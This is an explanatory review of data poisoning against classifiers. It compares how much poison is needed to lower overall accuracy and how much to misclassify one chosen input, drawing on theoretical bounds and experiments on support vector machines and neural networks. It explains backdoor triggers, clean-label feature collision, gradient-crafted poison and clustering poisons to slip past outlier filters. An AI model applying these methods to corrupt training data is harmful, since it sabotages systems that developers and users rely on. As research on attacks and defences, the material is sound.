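# How much training data must be poisoned to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, and how much to misclassify one chosen input

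## The two goals and how the amount of poison is counted

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Developers often gather training examples from the open web, users or outside vendors, and anyone who can add material to those sources may be able to get it into the training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a hypothetical company that floods an inbox with spam containing a competitor's name. The spam filter eventually treats the name as a sign of spam and blocks the competitor's genuine offers.

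### How poison changes what a classifier learns

A training set is a collection of examples, each of them an input paired with a label: a photograph, say, and the word "dog". The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and training is a search for good values of those numbers. A loss function scores the classifier on a single example. The score is close to zero when the classifier strongly favours the example's label and grows as it leans toward another. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

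L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, x is its input and y is its label. The search uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The training program averages the gradients of the examples, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The developer then measures the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on a test set of labelled inputs not used in training.

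Suppose an attacker slips r × n poisoned examples in among n clean ones. The average loss becomes

(clean loss + r × poison loss) / (1 + r)

and training settles where the gradients of the two parts cancel. With r = 0.03, the poison's average gradient at that point has to be about 33 times as large as the clean data's, and opposite in direction. This is less demanding than it sounds. A classifier fitted to clean data alone sits where the clean gradients already cancel among themselves, so almost any poison will shift it a little. In simple models, at least, the clean examples pull back harder the further the parameters move.

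A neural network classifies an input in two stages. The earlier layers, together called the feature extractor, turn the input into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a many-dimensional feature space. Inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together in this space, even if their pixels are quite different. The last layer divides the space among the classes. The surface between two classes is called the decision boundary, and poisoning works by moving it.

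### Errors anywhere, or one error in a known place

Indiscriminate poisoning corrupts training data to raise the error rate over all test inputs. In an illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker swaps the labels on some dogs and some parrots, which tilts the decision boundary and causes the classifier to mislabel photographs that the attacker didn't single out. Targeted poisoning aims to make the classifier mislabel one known test input, which the attacker does not alter. In the same illustration, the boundary stays roughly where it was except for a dent around a single photograph of a dog, which the classifier labels a parrot. The classifier still labels nearly everything else correctly, so the developer's accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack.

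A third kind of poisoning, the backdoor, makes the model misclassify any input carrying a chosen mark, called the trigger. The attacker might paste a yellow sticker onto some training images, label them all "parrot", and later put the sticker on whatever he wants the model to misclassify. Unlike a targeted attacker, he has to alter the input he wants misclassified as well as the training data.

The two goals have similar mathematical forms. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) define the indiscriminate attacker's problem as choosing the poison that maximises the trained model's loss on a held-out sample of ordinary data. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the targeted attacker's problem as minimising the loss on a single pair, the target input and the wrong label the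 attacker wants for it. Both are nested optimisation problems, because evaluating any choice of poison exactly requires training a model on it. The goals differ in the number of inputs on which the attack must succeed.

Papers name these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes targeted and backdoor poisoning as violations of a system's integrity, and general data poisoning as a violation of its availability. Indiscriminate poisoning is therefore also called an "availability attack", and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also calls it an "untargeted attack". *Securing AI Systems* (2025) says backdoors can count as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives backdoors as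 its example of the targeted kind. A claim about how many poisons a "targeted" attack needs may therefore concern one unaltered photograph, or every photograph that carries a backdoor trigger such as a sticker. The narrower meaning, misclassifying one known and unaltered input, is the one that contrasts clearly with a general loss of accuracy.

### What the attacker may do, and what he knows

An attacker who can only add examples leaves all the clean ones in place. If he can replace examples, each poison also removes a clean one, and if he can relabel them, each change turns a correct example into a wrong one. The number of poisons he needs can depend heavily on which of these he can do. If a classifier labels a point by majority vote among the training examples near it, and all ten of those are correctly labelled, he must add eleven wrongly labelled examples to outvote them, but relabel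 only six. Lu and colleagues study adding, which they consider more realistic because changing existing data would require breaching the developer's database. Xu and colleagues mainly study replacement.

An attacker may also need the poison's labels to look correct. Label flipping, the crudest attack, changes the labels but not the images, so a person who checks the data may notice. Clean-label poison is a slightly altered training example whose label still looks correct to a person. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) limit the change to each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 255. They also found that some earlier attacks described as clean-label had visibly distorted their images. In feature collision, which can use such small changes, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a parrot picture until the feature extractor places it very close to the target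 dog. The picture still looks like a correctly labelled parrot, but it trains the classifier to assign the label "parrot" at the dog's position in feature space.

Researchers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give him the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set, reasoning that a defence should hold against a fully informed opponent. Lu and colleagues give him the training data, the model and the procedure, but not the test set. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), the attacker knows neither the model's design nor any training data except the poison he injects. A targeted attacker must at least know his target. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, warn that poison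 built for one test input can't be expected to work on another, even in the same class. Xu and colleagues assume a "white-box" attacker, who sees everything relevant, because attacks built on a substitute model lose much of their strength. An attacker without that access would therefore probably need more poison than the amounts measured with a white-box attacker.

The last condition is how much of the network the developer trains. A developer with little data often takes a feature extractor trained by somebody else, freezes it, and fits only a new last layer. This makes the attack easier, because an attacker with access to the extractor can compute exactly where the target and each poison lie in feature space, and those positions do not change during training. When the developer trains from scratch, starting from random parameters, the extractor is also trained on the poisoned data, and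 a parrot whose features nearly matched the dog's in the attacker's copy may lie far from it in the finished model. Cinà and colleagues say this is why feature collision fails when the extractor is free to change. Some developers take a middle course and continue training an entire pretrained network. Papers use "fine-tuning" both for this and for fitting only the last layer, so the term alone does not show how hard the attack was.

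### Turning percentages into counts

Published poisoning rates do not all divide by the same thing. Koh and colleagues and Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisons by the number of clean examples. Xu and colleagues divide by the whole training set, poison included. If r is the first ratio, the second is r/(1 + r), because adding r × n poisons to n clean examples makes (1 + r) × n in all. In the other direction, a share s of the whole set is a ratio of s/(1 − s) to the clean part. Here is the conversion for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing:

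| Poison added, relative to the clean set | Images added to 50,000 | Share of the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.99% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 2.91% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 9.09% |
| 30% | 15,000 | 23.08% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 50.00% |

The discrepancy is negligible at 1% or 3%, but it is large at the bottom of the table, where a rate of 100% means that half of the data is poisoned, not all of it. An attacker who only adds data can never reach a share of 100%. Separate research on "unlearnable examples" studies changes to the existing training data, often all of it, usually made to stop others from training on it. Because this often leaves no clean data for the poison to outweigh, the percentages in that research have little bearing on how much poison an ordinary attacker needs.

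When poisoned images replace clean ones, the percentage replaced is also the poisoned share of the final training set. Replacing 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 gives 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones, so the total stays at 50,000. Adding 3 per cent gives 1,500 poisoned images in a set of 51,500, or about 2.9 per cent of the total.

The same percentage can also mean different numbers of images, depending on which training set it refers to. Lu and colleagues hold back 30% of CIFAR-10's training images for validation while they craft the poison. That leaves 35,000, so 3% is 1,050 images, not 1,500. The difference is larger in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Its budget on CIFAR-10 is always 1%, which means 25 images out of 2,500 when the developer fits only a last layer, and 500 out of 50,000 when training starts from scratch. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images,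 the benchmark instead fixes the count at 250. That is 0.25% of the full collection for a network trained from scratch, and 0.5% when the developer fits a last layer on half of it.

A fair comparison of attacks needs both the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate, because the same rate can have different effects on training sets of different sizes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed considerably and without a consistent trend. Lu and colleagues held the rate at 3% for two older indiscriminate attacks on handwritten digits, and the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

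Most published poisoning rates are budgets, meaning the largest number or share of examples that the attacker may corrupt, which the researchers set before running the experiment. If an attack succeeds with 500 images, 50 might also have been enough. If it fails, a better method might still succeed with the same budget. Experiments can therefore show that an amount of poison is enough, but showing that an amount is too small requires a proof. One such proof is a certificate, which guarantees that a given prediction stays the same under any poisoning of up to a stated number of examples.

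### Two measures of success

Researchers usually measure indiscriminate poisoning by how much accuracy the model loses. They train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, test both on the same inputs, and subtract the second model's accuracy from the first's. Koh and colleagues report test error, the share of wrong answers, which rises by as many percentage points as accuracy falls.

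The attack success rate of a targeted attack is the share of attempts in which the retrained model gives the target the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as a failure if the attacker wanted a dog to be labeled a frog and the model labels it a cat. When they train from scratch, they repeat each attack with eight random starting points, so the success rate for any one target moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues mostly average over 100 trials with randomly drawn targets, which still leaves a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is near one half.

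Loss of accuracy and targeted success rate can't be converted into each other. On CIFAR-10's test set, losing one point of accuracy means a net change of 100 images from right to wrong. A targeted attack with a 100% success rate only has to change the classification of one image, which is 0.01 points of accuracy. A 90% success rate is therefore not eighteen times as good as a five-point loss of accuracy. The two kinds of attack can be compared by how many examples, and what share of the training set, were poisoned to reach each goal, and under which assumptions about the attacker and the training.

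The open question is how much those amounts differ, and why. One proposed explanation is that a targeted attack has to outweigh the clean data only around its target, whereas lowering overall accuracy requires influencing much of the feature space. Eight cases, some theorems and some experiments, bear on this explanation. If it is right, the amount of poison needed should depend on how much clean data the attack must outweigh and how widely that data is spread, in both linear classifiers and large neural networks.

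## Why one known target is cheaper in theory

In a simplified classification task, inputs fall into 100 separate regions, and a test input is equally likely to land in any of them. Each region has one correct label, 0 or 1, and knowing one region's label doesn't help predict another's. The classifier labels a new input by majority vote among the training examples in its region, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. There are 10,000 correctly labelled training examples, spread evenly so that each region has 100.

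An attacker who relabels 51 of the 100 examples in one region, or 0.51% of the training set, wins that region's vote by 51 to 49. If he knows which input he wants misclassified, relabelling 51 examples in its region is enough. This raises the overall error by only one percentage point, because 99 in 100 test inputs fall in other regions. Raising the error by ten points would take 510 relabelled examples across ten regions, and making the classifier wrong everywhere would take 5,100.

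A better rule than majority voting wouldn't protect the target. With 50 relabellings, the attacker can leave the target's region evenly split whichever label was correct, and the other regions contain no information about the target.

The gap between the two goals depends on how many regions share the 10,000 examples:

| Regions | Examples per region | Relabellings to force one known target | Relabellings to add 10 points of overall error |
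|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 501 (5.01%) | 501 (5.01%) |
| 100 | 100 | 51 (0.51%) | 510 (5.10%) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 (0.06%) | 600 (6.00%) |

With more regions, fewer clean examples support each label, so misclassifying a known target takes less poisoned data. The amount needed to raise overall error by ten points hardly changes. It rises slightly in the last row only because a majority of ten examples is six.

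This illustration ignores sampling variation. If 10,000 examples fell into 100 regions at random, some regions would get about 80 and others about 120, so the number of poisoned examples needed to misclassify a target would depend on its region.

The regions can differ in size. If training and test inputs come from the same source, a region that receives a share p of the test inputs holds about the same share of the training examples. To capture that region, the attacker must relabel slightly more than half of its examples, and doing so raises the overall error by p. Each 1% of the training set that the attacker relabels therefore adds at most about two percentage points of error. Targeting rare regions doesn't raise this limit, because the error added shrinks along with the number of examples to relabel.

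Coverage is the amount of feature space that the poison can influence, weighted by how often test inputs fall there. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy needs a roughly fixed amount of poison per unit of coverage, but misclassifying a single known target takes less poison the less often inputs fall in its region.

### How much overall error a share of poison can cause

Relabelling examples at random is inefficient. If the attacker randomly relabels 4,000 of the 10,000 examples, the correct label keeps a 60 to 40 majority in a typical region, and only one or two regions flip by chance. The attacker could flip 78 regions by choosing which 4,000 examples to relabel.

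Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the general version of this point, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose each label flips with probability η, where η is below one half. A classifier whose true error is R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η) × R

At η = 40%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 40% of the labels and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 42%. The perfect classifier still has fewer disagreements, so a learner (the procedure that turns a training set into a classifier) can find it by minimising them. But the gap between the two has shrunk from 10 points at η = 0 to 2, and the number of examples that guarantees success grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 here.

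An adversary who can change only the labels of randomly selected examples gains little by choosing which ones to flip. Diochnos shows that learning by minimising disagreements is statistically no harder in that case than with random flips. An adversary who can also change the inputs is much more dangerous, because he can concentrate his examples in one place.

Valiant introduced this stronger model, malicious noise, in 1985. The adversary controls each training example with probability η and can replace it with any input and any label. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below ε when η is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. The theorem covers any family containing two classifiers that agree on one input and disagree on another.

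Diochnos's version of the proof uses just those two inputs, u and v, where v makes up a share ε of the clean data. The two candidate classifiers agree on u and disagree on v. The adversary replaces each example he gets hold of with a wrongly labelled copy of v. Wrongly labelled copies of v then make up a share η of the training data, and correctly labelled copies make up (1 − η)ε. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these shares are equal, and the training data look the same whichever candidate is right.

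For ε = 10%, the threshold is 9.1%. Out of 10,000 examples, about 909 are copies of v with the wrong label, another 909 are copies of v with the correct label, and the remaining 8,182 are copies of u. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) studied a still stronger adversary, in a model called nasty noise. This adversary sees the training set and chooses which examples to corrupt, which makes it closer to the attacker in most poisoning research. In the construction with u and v, it can leave u alone and relabel half the copies of v. When v makes up 10% of the data, that takes 500 relabellings out of 10,000 examples instead of 909 replacements. The threshold in this construction is therefore ε/2, so corrupting 1% of the data causes two percentage points of error, as in the region task.

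In principle, the developer can hold the damage to about that level. Suppose a perfect classifier exists and the attacker has corrupted a share η of the training examples. The perfect classifier disagrees with at most that share of the poisoned set, so a learner that minimises disagreements will find a classifier that also disagrees with at most η. On the original clean data, this classifier can be wrong on unaltered examples making up at most a share η of all the examples, and on the altered ones, which make up at most another η. Its error on those data is therefore at most 2η. With enough examples, about the same limit applies to its error on new inputs.

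So the overall error an attacker can force is on the order of η, the share of the training data he corrupts. The number of regions affects how many examples count as "enough", but it doesn't multiply that error.

### A known target when a perfect classifier exists

Targeted attacks need a different measure of error. In each trial, the attacker sees a randomly drawn training set of n examples and one randomly drawn test example, the target. He may change up to ηn of the training examples. The developer then trains a classifier without knowing the target, and the attacker wins if it misclassifies the target. The targeted error is the share of trials he wins.

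The attacker can choose new poison for each target, so targeted error can be high even when each poisoned model is accurate. In the task with 100 regions, an attacker who can relabel 51 training examples achieves a targeted error of 100%, although every poisoned model still labels 99% of inputs correctly.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, found that a learner can succeed under these conditions if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set. For example, an attacker with a budget of √n can poison 100 examples in a training set of 10,000 and 1,000 in a set of one million, so the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the budget is a fixed share of the data, the attacker can push the targeted error towards 100% in some tasks.

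Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) studied tasks where a perfect classifier exists in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. They showed that the lowest achievable targeted error is of the order of dη when a share η of the training data is poisoned. Here d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because some sets of three points allow all eight labellings and no set of four allows all sixteen. The task with 100 independent regions has a VC dimension of 100.

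The lower bound comes from a distribution with one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each appearing with probability η/2. In a training set of n examples, a rare input has ηn/2 copies on average, which is half the attacker's budget. The attacker can therefore usually relabel every copy of whichever rare input is the target. Because the rare inputs have independent labels, the target's correct label can't be inferred from the other training examples.

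Suppose an attacker can relabel 20 of 10,000 training examples (0.2%). The data include 100 rare inputs with about ten copies each, which together make up 10% of test cases. If the learner predicts the most common label among an input's copies, an attacker who knows the target before choosing which examples to relabel can force an error on nearly any one of those test cases. An indiscriminate attacker with the same budget can change the majority label of only about three rare inputs, which raises overall error by 0.3 percentage points.

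Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can keep the targeted error to the order of dη. Their learner splits the training set into about 7ηn groups, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote among the classifiers. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 20 poisoned ones, this makes 140 groups of about 71 examples. The poisoned examples can affect at most 20 groups, or one seventh of them.

Groups can also misclassify the target without any poison. A known learning method misclassifies at most d/(k + 1) of new inputs after training on k clean examples, so each group's error is at most about 7ηd. The chance that a sixth or more of the groups misclassify the same target is at most six times as large, or 42ηd. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth of the groups are wrong without poison and the poison corrupts at most another sixth, so the majority is still right.

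Smaller groups would isolate the poison better, so the attacker would need to spoil more of them, but each classifier would learn less. A richer family of classifiers, meaning one with a higher VC dimension, needs more examples in each group, so the attacker would need to spoil fewer groups.

Together with the bound for overall accuracy, this result generalizes the counting argument. Poisoning a share η of the training data can force an overall error of at most about 2η, but it can force a targeted error that grows with dη. An attacker who wants to succeed on a given fraction of known targets may therefore need only about 1/d as much poison as one who wants to cause the same overall error.

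### When even the best classifier makes mistakes

Real data often contain very similar inputs with different labels, so no classifier in the family labels every input correctly. Theorists call this the agnostic setting. They measure the excess error, which is the targeted error minus the clean-data error of the best classifier in the family.

Hanneke and colleagues study the simplest such case, in which there is only one input and its label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. The learner receives n tosses and has to predict the next one. The attacker sees all n + 1 tosses and may change up to ηn of the first n before the learner receives them.

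Suppose the coin is fair, the learner predicts by majority vote, and n is 10,000. About 95 times in 100, the number of 1s falls within 100 of 5,000, so changing about 100 tosses, or 1% of the data, is enough to give either side the majority. The attacker knows the next toss, so he gives the majority to the wrong side. This makes the prediction wrong almost every time, up from half the time, which is the best anyone can do with a fair coin.

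No deterministic rule, meaning one that always predicts the same thing from the same tosses, avoids this problem. Let α(p) be the probability that such a rule predicts 1 after clean tosses of a coin with bias p. A sensible rule has α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Since α is a polynomial in p, it is continuous, so it must equal one half at some bias q, and the attacker chooses a coin with that bias.

A theorem by Talagrand about random sequences implies that, for almost every sequence of n tosses of this coin, changing at most √(n × ln 2n) tosses can make the rule predict 1, and changing at most that many can also make it predict 0. That is about 315 changes (3.1%) for 10,000 tosses and about 3,800 (0.4%) for a million, so the share the attacker needs to change falls as the dataset grows.

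Hanneke and colleagues concluded that a deterministic learner cannot in general keep its targeted error below twice the best classifier's error. They also gave a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most a constant multiple of the best classifier's error plus a term of order dη. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner can do better, which had been an open question. Their learner's targeted error exceeds the best classifier's by at most order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor, and no learner can do substantially better on every task.

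In the coin game, the learner can defend against the attacker by drawing about 1/η tosses at random and taking their majority, where η is the fraction of tosses the attacker has changed. Suppose the attacker has changed 100 tosses out of a million. Then η is 0.01%, and the learner draws 10,000 tosses, of which one on average has been changed. Reversing the majority in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically takes dozens of changes, so a single change seldom matters.

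The smaller sample gives a less accurate estimate of the coin's bias, with an error of around 1/√10,000, or 1%. If the coin is nearly fair, the estimate will sometimes make the less likely side look more likely. This mistake adds little loss because the two sides are almost equally likely. The loss from the small sample and the loss from the poison are both of the order of √η, which is 1% here.

Simple subsampling does not give the desired bound for more complicated families, because changing a few examples in a small sample may completely change which classifier is chosen. Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose the classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Changing a share η of the examples moves every L by at most η, and therefore changes each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A smaller t makes the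 choice harder to manipulate but less accurate. For m classifiers and enough data, setting t to √(ln m / η) balances these effects and gives an excess error of order √(η × ln m). The full proof first reduces a possibly infinite family to a finite set of representatives, and d then replaces ln m in the bound, again up to logarithmic factors.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a suitably built learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker can see its random numbers. The attacker has to fix the coin's bias before the learner draws those numbers, so he can't place it exactly where that run of the learner switches from 0 to 1.

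### From one coin to d coins

Randomness cannot reduce the excess error in the coin game below the order of √η. As the coin's bias rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, a learner must switch from predicting 0 most of the time to predicting 1 most of the time. Otherwise it would lose about √η in accuracy even without any poison.

The range is 2√η wide, so it contains about 1/√η steps of width 2η. The probability of predicting 1 must therefore rise by on the order of √η over at least one of those steps. The attacker picks the coin in the middle of that step. By changing a fraction of about η of the tosses, he can make them look like tosses of the coin at either end of the step, and he chooses the end that makes the wrong prediction more likely.

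Chornomaz and colleagues extend this to a family with VC dimension d by replacing the one coin with d coins. Each training example is a toss of one coin, picked at random, and the example records which coin it was. The target is one more toss of a randomly picked coin. The attacker can spend his whole budget of ηn on the target's coin, which has only about n/d tosses. The poisoned share of those tosses is

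ηn ÷ (n/d) = ηd

If a million tosses are split evenly among 100 coins and all 100 poisons fall on the target coin, the poisoned share is 0.01% overall but 1% among that coin's 10,000 tosses. With d coins and an overall share of η, the target coin's share is dη, so √η becomes √(dη) in the bound for a single coin.

The calculation gives the right budget, but it isn't a complete proof because it assumes that tosses of the other 99 coins don't help predict the target. The attacker has to fix all the biases in advance, and a learner might exploit a pattern in them. If every coin had the same bias, for example, a learner could pool all million tosses to estimate it. The 100 poisons would then again make up only 0.01% of the relevant data, and the attacker would lose the advantage of concentrating them.

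Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each coin's bias independently at random. The other coins then carry no information about the target's coin, so the learner must rely on that coin's 10,000 tosses, which the attacker can poison at the local rate. The biases must come from a distribution that is hard for every learner, because the attacker can no longer tailor a bias to a particular learner's weakness.

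For a local rate of 1%, a distribution of the kind they use sets the coin's bias to one of nine values half the time, spaced 0.02 apart from 0.42 to 0.58, and to 0.41 or 0.59 the other half. On those two outer coins, a learner that hedges between 0 and 1 loses accuracy even without poison. To avoid this loss, the learner has to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, where the attacker can exploit a shift of 0.01 in either direction. If the learner spreads the switch evenly over the nine gaps, its probability of predicting 1 rises by about 11 points per gap. The attacker then gains about half of that, or 5.6 points of excess error, whenever the coin is one of the nine.

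The same construction also implies that, for any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. So if the poisoned share stays constant, collecting more data can't be relied on to remove this error.

Targeted attacks can require even less poisoned data in the agnostic setting, because √(dη) is larger than dη when dη is below one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, succeeding in an extra 10% of trials with d = 100 requires poisoning about 0.1% of the training data when a perfect classifier exists, and about 0.01% when none does.

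Near-ties account for the difference. In a region where 52 examples have the label 1 and 48 have the label 0, three relabellings reverse the vote. This does little for an indiscriminate attacker, because it raises the error in that region only from 48% to 52%. A targeted attacker knows the label of his input, and if it is 1, the same three relabellings cause the classifier to get that input wrong. In the agnostic setting, the limit of 2η on overall damage still holds as a limit on excess error, provided that the developer has enough data and can find the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels.

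### How far the formulas apply to real attacks

The lower bounds apply to data arranged to suit the attacker, and ordinary data may suit the attacker less. In the construction by Hanneke and colleagues, each rare input appears just rarely enough that the attacker's budget can wipe out the evidence about it. Gao and colleagues also analysed linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the learner can only choose such classifiers, targeted attacks defeat learning once the poisoned share is of the order of 1/√d. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is 10% of the data, whereas under the worst-case formula 1% could be enough.

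The upper bounds apply to specially designed learners. Researchers designed them to find out what is possible with unlimited computing power, and nobody trains an image classifier that way. An ordinary learner may be easier to attack. Even for linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee weakens from 42dη to 20d³η if the learner has to output a single linear classifier instead of a vote among several. They do not know whether the guarantee has to be weaker in that case.

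The constants are too loose to predict how much poison an attack would need. When a perfect classifier exists, the proven upper limit on the targeted error is 42dη and the lower limit is dη/32, capped at 1%. These differ by a factor of at least 1,344, and Hanneke and colleagues list closing the gap as an open problem. In the example with 20 relabellings and 100 rare inputs, the upper limit exceeds 800%, so it does not constrain the error.

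The agnostic bounds have the same weakness. Chornomaz and colleagues prove a lower limit of √(dη)/36 and an upper limit of 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)). The upper limit is below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million, which for d = 100 is roughly one poisoned example in 23 million.

The VC dimension, d, may be the wrong quantity to use for large neural networks. If a network can fit every possible labelling of its n training inputs, d is at least n. A single poisoned example then makes dη at least 1, so any outcome is consistent with the formula. The formula also can't be used to explain why one photograph might be harder to attack than another, because d describes the whole family of classifiers and is the same for every target.

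Gao and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. Methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that more complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes their prediction at a single point easier to change. This is some evidence that a richer family of classifiers leaves fewer clean examples supporting each prediction, though the experiments compared whole methods and did not vary the VC dimension by itself.

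## Linear classifiers: the same 3% of poison does very different damage

A single poisoned example can greatly influence a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way, unlike the specially designed learners behind the theoretical guarantees. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained classifiers to tell apart two handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0) using 100 images at a time. In the runs they illustrate, adding one poisoned image, equal to 1% of the clean training set, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. But results varied a lot from one random training set to another, and 100 images is very few, so the experiment is weak evidence of what 1% poison would do to a large training set.

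A support vector machine is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of the input x, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight. It then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score, and the score's sign decides the class. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, the loss on one example is the hinge loss:

ℓ = max(0, 1 − y × (w·x + b))

Here w·x is the weighted sum. The loss is zero for an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary, but for one on the wrong side it grows linearly with the distance from the boundary, without limit.

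### Choosing poison with retraining in mind

For an indiscriminate attack like this one, the attacker's nested optimisation problem is:

choose the poison P that maximises L_test(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(θ) on the clean data plus P

Biggio and colleagues start with a copy of a real image, such as a 7, and label it "1". They train on the enlarged set, then calculate how slightly changing each of the image's 784 pixels would alter the retrained classifier and therefore its loss on 500 held-out images. They adjust the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising. This avoids retraining on every possible image. By the end, the bottom of the 7 has straightened and looks more like a 1. The adjusted image does far more damage than the mislabelled 7 they started with.

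This works without trial and error because the gradients of all the training examples cancel at the trained parameters. Changing a pixel of the poison upsets that balance, and the parameters have to move to restore it. For small changes,

change in θ = −H⁻¹ × change in the poison's contribution to the gradient

where H, the Hessian, records how quickly the total gradient changes as each parameter moves. Where the clean data constrain a parameter tightly, the relevant part of H is large and the poison barely moves it.

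The gradient search is slow, and it can stop at a local maximum instead of finding the most damaging poison. Koh and colleagues found a faster method, which picks a bad classifier first and then solves for poison that would make training produce it. On a collection of emails, this method reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while the gradient search took 286 minutes. However, the attacker may pick a classifier that he can't produce with the amount of poison he is allowed, a limit that also matters for neural networks.

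### Poison that has to pass a filter

The emails came from the Enron collection, which has 4,137 training emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Koh and colleagues added 3% poison, or about 124 emails, which raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, sorted into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 29%.

The poison also had to get past an automatic filter that discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before training. Koh and colleagues tried five ways of measuring "unusual" and counted only the damage that an attack could do against all of them. Each text was represented as a list of word counts, and a poisoned list might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

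One of the filters removes examples that lie far from their nearest neighbours. An attacker can defeat it by placing the poisons close together, so that they are each other's neighbours. In theory, this doesn't make the attack less effective. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker who can produce a classifier with a given number of poisons can produce the same classifier by placing them at just two points, one for each class. The theorem assumes that the filter stays fixed, that the permitted region for each class is convex, and that the attacker can use fractional copies of a point.

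So poison in two places can cause errors across the whole test set. The attacker doesn't need to put poison near every input he wants misclassified.

Yet the same budget hardly affected a classifier trained on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already found a similar contrast in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). They calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do after filtering, and found that the 1s and 7s were resilient even with a simple filter, whereas 3% poison could raise the IMDB error from 12% to 23%. With 30% poison, however, they increased the error on the 1s and 7s by 39 percentage points.

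### Seven datasets at the same budget

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why poisoning barely lowers accuracy on some datasets. They ran four of the strongest known attacks against classifiers with no filter, again adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean set, and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. The attacks usually did about the same damage on a given dataset, so the choice of attack probably doesn't explain the large differences between datasets.

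| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Error after | Increase in points | Increase with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 24.7% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 34.8% | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.3% | 33.1 | 33.0 |

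The first four columns are for support vector machines. Logistic regression is another linear classifier, with a smoother loss function. Adult is a set of census records used to predict income, and Dogfish consists of features that a neural network extracted from photographs of dogs and fish.

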